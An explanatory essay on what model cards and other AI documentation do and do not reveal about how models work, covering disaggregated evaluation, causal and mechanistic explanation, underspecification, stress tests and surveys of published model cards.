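# What model documentation does and does not explain about how an AI model works

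## What model documentation records and what an explanation adds

Model documentation is written material that the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model publishes to describe what the model is for, how it was made, how well it performs and where it tends to fail. The best-known form is the model card, a one- or two-page record of a single model, which researchers at Google and the University of Toronto proposed in 2018. Its intended readers include software developers, corporate buyers, policymakers and the people whom a model's outputs affect. Much of a model card consists of test results. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether test results also explain to these readers how the model arrives at its outputs, and whether the readers need to know.

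A model in this sense is a program whose rules come from training on examples rather than from a person writing them line by line. Its developers choose a general form, often a neural network, which is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations controlled by adjustable numbers called weights. They give the network examples with known answers, and a training procedure repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to bring the network's answers closer to the correct ones. The result is a file of perhaps millions or billions of weights. The developers can run the model, but they cannot simply read the rule it follows from those weights.

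For example, a model that detects smiles takes a photograph as a grid of numbers and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The developers pick a threshold, say 0.5, and count every photograph that scores at least that much as smiling. They then test the model on photographs from the same source that they kept out of training. The model's held-out performance is how well its results match the labels that people gave those photographs.

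### The nine sections of a model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) designed the model card, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, in response to failures that had been discovered late. Commercial face recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, and she and her collaborators later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionately more errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers could hardly have foreseen this from the documentation, because developers who supplied any included very little about performance. Mitchell and colleagues compare this to car safety, where testers introduced crash dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers had found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

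The core of the card is therefore disaggregated evaluation, in which the developer reports performance separately for each group or condition instead of as one average. Combinations of groups matter too, since a model can do acceptably on men and on older people but badly on older men. The paper includes a finished card for a smile detector, which shows what each of the nine sections is for.

The *Model Details* section gives the model's makers, date, version and type. The smile detector is version 1 of a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters across an image in successive layers. Its makers first trained it to recognise faces, then trained it further to distinguish smiling from not smiling. Under *Intended Use* they list adding cartoon smiles to photographs, describing pictures to blind people and finding smiling photographs in a collection. They intend the model particularly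 for younger users. They say it is not suitable for detecting emotion, because annotators labelled smiles by physical appearance and not by what the person felt.

*Factors* lists groups and conditions across which performance might vary. The developers name gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity, but test only gender and age because no public set of smile photographs had labels for the rest. *Metrics* gives four error rates. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it misses. The false discovery rate is the share of faces labeled smiling that are not smiling, and the false omission rate is the share of faces labeled not smiling that are. At a threshold of 0.5, all four rates are between 0.04 and 0.14.

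*Evaluation Data* and *Training Data* are short because the data for both come from CelebA, a public collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs (*Generative Counterfactual Introspection for Explainable Deep Learning*, 2019). *Quantitative Analyses* contains charts of the error rates by age and gender, with 95% confidence intervals. *Ethical Considerations* is a brief note that the faces belong to public figures. In *Caveats and Recommendations*, the developers acknowledge that they have no results for race or skin type and only two classes for gender, and they describe the better test set they would have liked. The people who designed the form filled in this card as a demonstration, and other developers vary in how much of the form they complete.

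### What the card leaves open about older men

Mitchell and colleagues point out that the charts show a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups, which means that the model is wrong unusually often when it labels an older man as smiling. Men as a whole also have a higher false negative rate, so the model misses more of their real smiles. The developers therefore suggest that the model may suit an application that picks out "fun moments" from a photo collection better than one where the absence of a smile matters, and that further training on images of older men may make the error rates more equal across groups.

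A company that makes photo albums can act on that advice without knowing anything more. But the card doesn't explain why the model makes these errors on photographs of older men. The creases around an older man's mouth at rest may resemble those of a smile, moustaches may hide the lips, CelebA may have too few older men, or the annotators may have disagreed more often about them. Adding more images of older men would help if there are too few, but might do little if the problem is the labels.

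There is also a purely arithmetical candidate. Let *p* be the share of a group's photographs in which the person really smiles, and write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then the false discovery rate is

$$FDR = \frac{FPR\,(1-p)}{FPR\,(1-p) + (1-FNR)\,p}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the model's false positive and false negative rates are both 10% for everyone. In a group where half the photographs show smiles, the false discovery rate is 10%. In a group where only 30% do, it is about 21%, even though the model's error rates are the same. The false discovery rate for older men may therefore be higher simply because fewer of their photographs show smiles. Readers can check this explanation because the card also charts false positive rates, but it provides no way to check explanations involving creases or moustaches.

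### "How well it works" and "how it works"

The founding paper gives model cards two different aims, showing how well a model works and helping people understand how it works. In the abstract, Mitchell and colleagues promise "transparency into how well artificial intelligence technology works", and in their closing discussion they describe the card as a report on what a model is and "how well it works". But in their list of intended readers, they write that people affected by a model can use the card to "better understand how it works" or to pursue remedies.

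"Model Cards for Model Reporting" mentions methods for looking into a model's workings in only one passage, on extra details that a developer may add. Its examples include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced an output, and TCAV, which measures how sensitive a model's output is to a concept that people can recognise. None of the model card's nine sections has a prompt for these methods, and neither of the paper's two finished cards includes any.

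One can read too much into the wording, since "how it works" in everyday speech often just means how a thing behaves. A person who learns that a system errs mostly on people like her can use that in a complaint. Mitchell and colleagues also call the card one tool among many, alongside outside audits and adversarial testing, and they admit that its accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever fills it in. Still, a reader who takes "how it works" literally will look for information that the card's designers did not ask developers to provide.

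### Five questions about one model

Different readers have different questions about a model. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts a system's builders, who want to know whether it works as intended, with the people it makes decisions about, who want to know whether they were treated fairly and what they could do differently next time. Five questions about the smile detector are worth keeping separate, because evidence that answers one may not help answer another.

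| Question | Kind of answer | Where the card bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| What is the model for? | A statement of purpose | *Intended Use* |
| How well does it do? | Performance, overall and by group | *Metrics*, *Evaluation Data*, *Quantitative Analyses* |
| Why did it label this photograph "smiling"? | A causal explanation | No section; an optional extra |
| By what steps does it get from photograph to score? | A mechanistic explanation | The network type, in *Model Details* |
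| Why did its developers build it this way? | A process explanation | Scattered remarks on data, labels and threshold |

Unlike purpose and performance, the other three kinds of answer need further theory. Philosophers of science had worked out much of that theory before anyone proposed a model card.

The philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account gives "why" a testable meaning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* presents it, C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. An intervention is an experimental manipulation that affects E, if at all, only through C. Explaining why E took the value it did requires a true generalisation E = f(C) and the actual value of C, which together must show what E would have been had C been different. The explanation leaves out factors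 that make no difference to E, so an explanation of the electric field around a charged wire includes the wire's shape but not its colour. A causal explanation of a model's output therefore describes how the output would change if a given factor changed.

Error rates by group don't explain why a model makes more errors on some groups than others, however finely the developer divides the groups. Photographs of older men, for example, may differ from the rest in skin, hair, beard and pose, so a developer can't tell from average error rates which of these differences affect the model's errors.

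Four of the card's designers soon tried the missing experiment, on a different smile classifier that they also trained on CelebA. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, built a second network, a generator G, which turns a list of 128 numbers, z, into a realistic face. For each attribute, such as youth or heavy makeup, they looked for a direction d in which to shift the numbers so that the attribute grows stronger. They found it by taking the lists for 800 images with the attribute and 800 without, and fitting a boundary between the two sets; d points straight across it. Adding d to z then gives much the same face with, for instance, more makeup. If f is the classifier's score, its sensitivity to the attribute is the average change over many random faces:

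$$S = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(G(z+d)) - f(G(z))\,]$$

The classifier's scores shifted as the attributes changed, and for some faces the label switched between smiling and not smiling even though the mouth looked nearly the same throughout. The effect was larger for faces that already scored near the threshold. The error table for the same classifier could not have shown this. It lists a false positive rate of 17.7% for faces that annotators had not marked as young and 13.4% for faces they had, a gap that could have many causes.

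Woodward's definition makes a weakness in the experiment easy to state. The direction for makeup often altered the hair as well, so the change in hair might have caused a change in score. Denton and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They checked by eye that the smiles stayed constant, but did not use a large panel of human judges. They also chose not to manipulate gender. Their result therefore does not explain the result for older men on the original card, though it does show what an explanation would look like.

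A model card can contain this kind of evidence. The second example in Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a model that scores online comments for toxicity. Its testers wrote template sentences and swapped in different identity terms. The first version of the model did badly on sentences with "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". Because the testers controlled the templates and varied the identity term, the result comes close to an intervention on the word, and the card reports it in its ordinary performance charts.

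**Mechanisms.** A causal answer can be correct without explaining what happens inside the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a parallel from medicine, where a randomised trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without revealing how the drug acts in the body. Explaining that requires the mechanism. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives the standard account, which defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly bring about a change from a starting condition to an end condition. For example, a nerve cell releases transmitter molecules, the molecules drift across a gap and bind to receptors on the next cell, and the binding changes that cell's electrical state. If the sequence is written as A → B → C, the arrows are the part that explains the change, so the explanation is incomplete if one is missing.

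Machamer and colleagues wrote about neurobiology and molecular biology and left open how far their account extends. It applies fairly naturally to neural networks, because they have parts and a fixed order of operations. A mechanistic explanation of the smile detector would show how its internal parts and steps cause its output. It would describe which filters respond to which patterns in the image, how later layers combine those responses, and how the combination yields a score. The card's entry "Convolutional Neural Net" identifies the kind of parts but omits nearly all the steps by which they produce the score.

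How much detail such an explanation needs is disputed. Carl Craver, one of the three, regards the classic Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse as a mere "mechanism sketch", because it includes the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane but not the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. His critics reply that leaving detail out can improve an explanation. Neural networks make the demand for detail harder to defend. The file of weights and the network's layout together specify every arithmetical step from pixel to score, but hardly anyone who read them would learn why the network classifies a face as smiling. Craver's side can answer that only relevant detail counts. That seems right, but it is still difficult to find out which of the millions of steps are relevant.

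Knowing how a system works helps people predict the effects of changes that nobody has tried. For example, a biologist who knows how cells build proteins can work out what altering one base of DNA would do. Scores on held-out data cannot replace this knowledge, because one training procedure can produce many models that score equally well but behave differently in other settings. Researchers call this underspecification.

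Someone who knew every step of how a model works might still ask whether the steps are defensible. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) separate two complaints about machine learning that people often confuse. An inscrutable model has rules that defy understanding even on direct inspection. A nonintuitive model may have readable rules, but they rest on statistical relationships that nobody can readily explain. A clearer description helps with an inscrutable model but does little for a nonintuitive one, since the reader already knows the rule and wants to know why it is the rule. Selbst and Barocas argue that answering this requires looking at how people developed the model, including the options they considered and dropped and the constraints they worked under. A process explanation is an account of the choices people made about the goal, data, labels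 and thresholds.

The model card for the smile classifier contains parts of an explanation. Annotators judged smiles by appearance. The developers chose the CelebA dataset "as a basic proof-of-concept". They set the threshold at 0.5 and note that all four error rates fall in the same range at that value. This may be why they chose it, or it may only be a description of the result.

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, uses a similar term for something else. In ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, a "process-based" explanation is a demonstration that an organisation followed good governance in designing and using its system, whereas an account of why a model came out as it did may just as well be a record of careless choices. (The page belongs to ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance that came under review after a new data law of June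 2025.)

A datasheet describes a dataset in roughly the way a model card describes a model, and records who collected the data, how and for what purpose. A factsheet, a format that IBM researchers proposed, is a supplier's declaration about a whole AI service, which may contain several models. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models issue a system card with a new release. This report is much longer, often a hundred pages or more, and most of it covers safety tests.

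## Theory and experiments: models that score alike but work differently

The error rates on a smile detector's card come from a limited set of photographs, and many different labelling rules could produce the same rates. More testing can narrow the possibilities, sometimes by a great deal. But even if the developer could record the label the detector gives to every possible photograph (its input-output behaviour), that record would not establish the detector's mechanism, which is the internal steps that lead to each label.

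### Counting the functions that fit a score

Suppose a model takes ten yes/no features as input, such as whether teeth are visible, and outputs yes or no. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. The developer knows the correct answers for 900 of them, and the model gets all 900 right. The output for each of the other 124 inputs could be yes or no, so 2¹²⁴ functions, or about 2 × 10³⁷, fit the known answers.

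This count overstates the practical problem, because nearly all of those functions give more or less random answers on the 124 inputs, and training procedures tend to favour simpler rules. The problem remains only if the functions that training finds still differ in ways that users would care about.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, put this formally. A training pipeline selects a predictor *f* from a class $\mathcal{F}$ of possible functions. The predictor's risk is its average penalty for errors on data from the same source, *P*, as the training data:

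$$\mathcal{R}_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\,\ell(f(X),Y)\,]$$

Here *X* is an input, *Y* is its correct answer and $\ell$ is the penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Let $\mathcal{F}^*$ be the set of predictors whose risk is about as low as the pipeline can achieve. The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many members of $\mathcal{F}^*$. This is a problem when those members behave differently on data from another source, because the developer can't use the held-out test to choose between them.

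Statisticians have a closely related idea, the Rashomon effect, which takes its name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, set out the usual definition. Choose a reference model $h_{ref}$ and a small amount of extra error ε that you would tolerate. The Rashomon set is every model in the class *H* that stays within that tolerance:

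$$R(H,\epsilon) = \{\,h \in H : \mathbb{E}[L(h,Z)] \le \mathbb{E}[L(h_{ref},Z)] + \epsilon\,\}$$

*L* is again the penalty and *Z* is the data. The Rashomon ratio is the set's size as a share of *H*, and researchers usually have to estimate it by sampling models. Predictive multiplicity is when equally good models give conflicting predictions for the same individual. A loan applicant might then be refused because the developer chose one model over another with the same score.

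The same problem can arise without a neural network. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days *D* that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/*D*, so early case counts can determine only that difference. For illustration, β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day. But the first pair implies a peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second a peak of under 5%. In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, models that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The forecast depended on the starting value of *D* used in the fitting procedure.

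### Two smile detectors with identical cards

Suppose one smile detector responds to the shape of the mouth and another responds to visible teeth. Developers test both on the same 1,000 posed portraits, 500 of people smiling and 500 of people not smiling. The mouth detector labels 50 unsmiling people as smiling because their lips curve upwards at rest, and it misses 50 people whose mouths hardly move when they smile. The teeth detector labels 50 unsmiling people with parted lips as smiling, and it misses 50 who smile with their mouths closed. All four error rates on a model card would be 10% for both detectors.

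Then a company runs the detectors on video calls. Among people who are talking, teeth show in 60% of unsmiling faces.

| Errors | Mouth detector | Teeth detector |
|---|---|---|
| 500 smiling portraits | 50 | 50 |
| 500 unsmiling portraits | 50 | 50 |
| 100 unsmiling people talking | 10 | 60 |

Visible teeth are a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the test data but fails when conditions change. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can come to depend on a shortcut. In some cases the shortcut improves the score, as when doctors have drawn ink around the moles that worry them, so any well-trained model will tend to use it. In other cases, such as the teeth, a model could score just as well without the shortcut, so whether it uses it may depend on chance.

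If nobody in the test portraits was talking, the company could not have found the problem by comparing error rates between groups, however it divided the portraits. Suppose instead that ten of the 500 unsmiling people were talking. The teeth detector would mistake about six of them for smiling and the mouth detector about one, for overall false positive rates of 11% and 10%, a difference well within the margin of error. If the card divides people by age and gender, the ten talkers may be spread over four groups, with two or three in each. A separate row for people who are talking could reveal the problem, but only if the developers had thought of talking as a factor and labelled the photographs for it. Even then, ten photographs would be too few, because the 95% confidence intervals would overlap. They would run from about 26% to 88% for the teeth detector and from 0% to 45% for the mouth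 detector.

Age and gender figures would show a difference if most of the talkers belonged to one group. For instance, the young women's photographs might come from a party where many of them were talking. The card would then report a high false positive rate for young women. That rate would be accurate for those photographs, but it would suggest adding more training photographs of young women, which would not help if the women were sitting silently.

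A stress test, which uses inputs chosen to reveal what a model relies on, would catch the problem. D'Amour and colleagues describe three types. A stratified evaluation compares performance across parts of a test set, as the disaggregated figures on a model card do. A shifted evaluation uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as frames from video calls. A contrastive evaluation changes one input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. For the smile detectors, a tester could photograph the same unsmiling people silent and in mid-sentence. Speech also moves the lips, so a more precise test would edit teeth into or out of a photograph and leave everything else unchanged. A hundred such photographs would be plenty to distinguish a 60% error rate from a 10% one.

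### Retraining a model with different random numbers

The two detectors are invented, but cases like this are common. Training involves chance, because a network's weights usually start at random values and the examples arrive in random order. A number called the random seed determines these choices, and developers seldom have a reason to prefer one seed to another. D'Amour and colleagues took several existing pipelines and retrained each model many times, changing little or nothing except the seed. They confirmed that the held-out scores were nearly equal, then ran stress tests on the models.

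Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs did not clearly predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Two copies typically disagreed on about 16% of the ordinary photographs, despite their nearly equal accuracy. They disagreed on about 51% of the photographs in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Thirty copies of a larger, more accurate model also varied far more in accuracy on some stress tests than on the ordinary test.

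The medical results are less dramatic but closer to what a model card reports. Ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test (p = 0.007). Ten versions of a skin-condition classifier differed in accuracy on each skin type. Sampling noise could explain most of these differences, though probably not those for skin type IV, which made up about a fifth of the test photographs (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues call the skin results exploratory. If they hold up, the error rates by group on a model card apply only to the trained model that was tested, and a developer who retrains it with a new seed would need to measure them again, even if the overall score stays the same.

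Another experiment directly changed the inputs to a model that uses American veterans' hospital records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Hospitals tend to do routine blood tests in the morning and order extra ones at other times for patients who need closer monitoring, so the timing of a test reflects the staff's routines and concerns as well as the patient's health. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model, using three types of network with five seeds each. All 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a 100-point accuracy measure. They then moved each patient's record to a different time of day and deleted blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between versions. The changes reversed many of the decisions made by two versions that differed only in their seed, but the reversals in each version were mostly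 for different patients or at different moments.

Because the researchers altered the inputs themselves, this comes close to a causal explanation in Woodward's sense. The explanation is imperfect because kidney function also varies somewhat over the day.

### One hundred language models and a swapped subject

The largest difference between models with equal scores comes from an earlier experiment on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Developers train BERT on a large amount of general text, then fine-tune it by training it a little further on a particular task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to decide whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on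 top.

On the standard held-out test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a stress test made of sentence pairs on which crude rules give the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model that only checks whether the words of the second sentence appear in the first will get this wrong. The results below are for pairs like this, in which the first sentence contains every word of the second but does not imply it. Guessing would score 50% on these pairs.

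| Type of sentence | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| With a relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| With two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |

The row for passives differs from the others. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers", and all 100 copies nearly always got such pairs wrong. Because every copy shares this failure, the cause must be something they have in common, such as the fine-tuning data or the pre-trained weights, rather than chance in fine-tuning.

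*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who compared the weights of the 100 models and found that the copies also differed internally. A model's error can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which each location is a setting of the weights, and training ends in a valley. The copies that did relatively well on HANS pairs with shared words were in a different valley from those that did badly. This makes it less likely that the good copies were just lucky on the test, but it doesn't show what steps either group follows.

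D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger version of BERT and found that the seed used in pre-training mattered too. They also fine-tuned 100 copies to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. But the copies differed in how closely their associations between jobs and gender matched American employment statistics, with correlations ranging from 0.26 to 0.51. Accuracy was almost unrelated to the strength of these associations, so a developer could have had a model with weaker stereotypes without losing accuracy.

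Some of the variation in scores between retrained models comes from which examples the test happens to contain. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a single task. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, which the paper estimates would fall to 0.21 with unlimited test data from the same source. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation came from real differences between the runs. A small difference between two held-out scores may therefore be due to the choice of test examples, but a range from 0% to 66% on one type of sentence is far too wide to explain this way.

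### Newer results from medicine

The experiments on BERT and ResNet-50 are old, and both models are tiny by current standards. Medical researchers are still working out what underspecification means for them, partly because their test sets are often small. In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) simulated comparisons between two models for medical images. They assumed that changing the seed moves a model's accuracy by about one percentage point, which is typical of earlier studies. Under that assumption, if one classifier beat another by six points on a test of fewer than 300 cases, there could still be more than a 5% chance that it was not really better. They based the one-point figure on datasets of a few hundred cases and expect less variation with larger datasets.

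In *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets*, Chak and Anderson (2026) looked for equally accurate models that use different information. They used METABRIC, a genetic dataset on breast tumours. They first trained ten models in the ordinary way and listed the 25 genes that each model weighted most heavily. Nine genes appeared on all ten lists, so a biologist might reasonably have concluded that those nine are especially important to the disease.

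Then Chak and Anderson trained three more models in sequence, adding a penalty whenever a new model's top genes overlapped with those of earlier models in the sequence. The three lists of top genes had no genes in common. Test accuracy was 82.2%, 78.2% and 80.6%, all within the range of the ordinary models. Changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of good models, so agreement among ten retrained models doesn't rule out very different alternatives.

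The study is small, and it overstates its strongest claim. Of the 75 genes on the new lists, 26 also appeared on the lists of the ten ordinary models, though the paper's conclusion describes the two sets as entirely separate. The third model did badly on a measure that penalizes drawing on too many genes, which makes its "top 25" less informative. A gene's weight in the first layer of a network is also only a rough guide to its effect on the output. Genes tend to vary together, so two models with different lists may be using much the same biological signal.

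### Networks that add in different ways

The outputs of all these models differed from each other on some inputs. Separating behaviour from mechanism requires models that give the same output on every input, and a task small enough to check this. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, used addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. Their clock had 59 numbers, so only 59 × 59 = 3,481 sums were possible. They trained small networks that got every sum right.

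The networks that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely place the numbers around a circle. Some then add the angles, a method they call the Clock algorithm. On a clock face, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

Others use what the researchers call the Pizza algorithm, which finds the point halfway between the two numbers. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies on the line through 7 and 1, as do the midpoints of 0 and 2 and of 3 and 11. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on this line, so the network can work out the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the midpoint. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre, where all the slices meet. The networks get around this by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each.

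The difference shows up in the mathematics. A network gives every candidate answer *c* a score *Q* and picks the highest. If *w* is the angle between successive numbers on a circle, the scores for the sum of *a* and *b* are

$$Q_{Clock} = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

$$Q_{Pizza} = |\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza formula doesn't contain *c*, so it scales every candidate's score equally and the same candidate still scores highest. But it makes the scores smaller when *a* and *b* are almost opposite each other. In a network that Zhong and colleagues identified as using Pizza, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in scores on each circle, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

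Zhong and colleagues could also push the networks towards one algorithm or the other. The Clock algorithm requires multiplying two inputs together, which is easier for a network with attention, a component that adjusts how much weight each input gets depending on the others. When the researchers gradually replaced attention with fixed weights, the networks switched fairly sharply from Clock to Pizza, and wider networks switched sooner. Many networks used neither algorithm, and only about a third of the single-layer ones arranged the numbers in circles.

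Whether these networks have the same input-output behaviour depends on what counts as the output. They give the same final answers but different scores, and detecting the Pizza pattern without examining a network's internals requires seeing its scores.

A more serious dispute is whether the algorithms differ at all. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one method. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. According to McCracken and colleagues, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of similar candidates, and the network picks the candidate common to all the groups.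 They found this pattern in networks of several designs and depths. Later that year, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, compared hundreds of trained networks and concluded that those with and without adjustable attention represent the numbers in equivalent ways.

McCracken and colleagues compare this to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. Whether those programs work "the same way" depends on how much detail one wants, as in the argument about Craver's mechanism sketches. The detail in Zhong and colleagues' account does matter for some purposes, such as compressing or modifying a network. When they cut a Pizza network down to its three main circles, its accuracy fell to 91.4%, and with only one circle it fell to 32.8%. A Clock network with three circles still scored 100%.

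Whatever the outcome of this dispute, two systems can give the same answers and work differently. A program that looked up all 3,481 answers in a stored table would behave exactly like a network that calculates them, so no one could distinguish the two from their answers alone. The newer papers cast doubt on how often ordinary training produces deeply different mechanisms.

Evidence on modern language models is much thinner. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the internal activity of eight openly available models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Qwen-3B and Mistral-7B had similar scores on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but Qwen-3B's activity was concentrated in far fewer dimensions. The measurements don't support the paper's conclusion that the two models use "distinct internal strategies", because how widely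 activity is spread reveals little about the steps that produce an answer. The two models also differ in size and maker, and they behave differently on a test of following instructions, where Qwen-3B scored 64.7% and Mistral-7B 55.0%. The study does show that similar benchmark scores can accompany quite different internal statistics, but nobody has done for a large language model what Zhong and colleagues did for addition.

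### How far better tests narrow the field

The gap between score and behaviour is largely a reason to build better tests. In the example with ten features, another 100 correct answers would cut the number of possible functions from 2¹²⁴ to 2²⁴, or about 17 million, and testing all 1,024 inputs would leave just one. A single well-chosen stress test is enough to reject the teeth detector. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests designed for each application, and note that choosing a better-behaved model from a set of equally accurate ones need not reduce accuracy. In a preliminary check, they trained a kidney model without time-of-day information, and it did just as well on held-out data.

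But developers can almost never test a model on every possible input. Even a black-and-white image of eight by eight pixels has 2⁶⁴ possible versions, which is more than 10¹⁹. Testers therefore have to choose what to test, and the smile detector's developers would still have to think of testing it on people who are talking. Success on one stress test is also a poor guide to success on another. Among the 100 copies of BERT that D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, scores on HANS had a correlation of 0.2 or less with scores on each of eleven other stress tests, even though two of those were also meant to catch models that rely on words the two sentences share. A card that lists several passed stress tests is therefore good evidence about the conditions tested but rather weak evidence about others.

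Zuin and Veloso suggest a way to get a warning without guessing the condition in advance. They train many models on different sets of features, keep those that perform well, and group them by which features contribute most to their predictions. Then they pick contrasting models and combine their predictions by vote. If the vote is nearly even, the input may be unlike the training data, and a person should be wary of the result. For example, a mouth detector and a teeth detector would disagree about many people who were talking. Zuin and Veloso report large improvements on some datasets, mainly where there were many good models to choose from.

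The method depends on at least some of the models being right. D'Amour and colleagues warn that averaging over a set of equally accurate models may do worse than carefully choosing one of them. A vote among McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT would not have revealed the errors on passive sentences, because nearly all the copies would have given the same wrong answer.

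## Surveys of published model cards and system cards

A stress test helps a buyer only if the developer publishes the results, and many published model cards contain none. Researchers have read hundreds of cards by hand and searched tens of thousands by computer. They found that developers leave much of the form blank, which they could fix with more effort. The usual forms and checklists also have no question about how a model produces its outputs, so a developer could complete every section without explaining this.

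### How much of the form developers complete

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, collected 132 documents. Fifty were model cards from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, 24 were from the code-sharing site GitHub and 28 were from companies. The other 30, included for comparison, were descriptions of models on GitHub that never mentioned model cards. The team turned the nine sections of the original model card form into 22 yes/no questions. They had first tried to judge how well each card covered a topic, but raters disagreed too much, so they asked only whether a card covered the topic at all. Even then, agreement between raters in a second trial was 0.59, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The team reworked the three worst questions, and one author then rated all the documents.

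Only four of the 22 topics appeared in at least half of the documents: the model's type, its date or version, its intended uses and the kind of input it expects. Only 32% of the documents covered when not to use the model, and fewer than 10% included any measurement to support their statements about ethics. Hugging Face displays every model's description under the label "Model Card", but on average these descriptions covered about as much as the documents that never used the term.

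A model card can be counted as answering one of these questions while giving very little information. One developer described the expected input only by calling the model a Dutch version of BERT, which leaves it unclear whether the model works on news, reviews or social media. Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that finds people, bags and faces in camera images, is far more specific. Nvidia warns that the model may fail in dark scenes, on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels and on objects more than 20% hidden. Someone installing cameras in a car park can act on these warnings immediately. The warnings don't explain why the model may miss small objects, but the installer probably doesn't need to know.

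*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covered far more cards in less depth. Fewer than half of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022 had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. An automated keyword search of the 32,111 cards found a training section in 74.3% of them, a limitations section in 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, from roughly 4% of all cards, contained sentences about results, although a method that classifies sentences may well miss scores in tables. Among the 100 most popular cards, 47% had an evaluation section and 39% had a limitations section. Most of those limitations sections included a disclaimer, for example that the model was "not intended for production".

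Readers would look for an explanation of the training process in the training section, which most often covered settings such as the number of passes through the data. These settings help someone repeat the training, but they don't explain why the developer chose that data or that goal.

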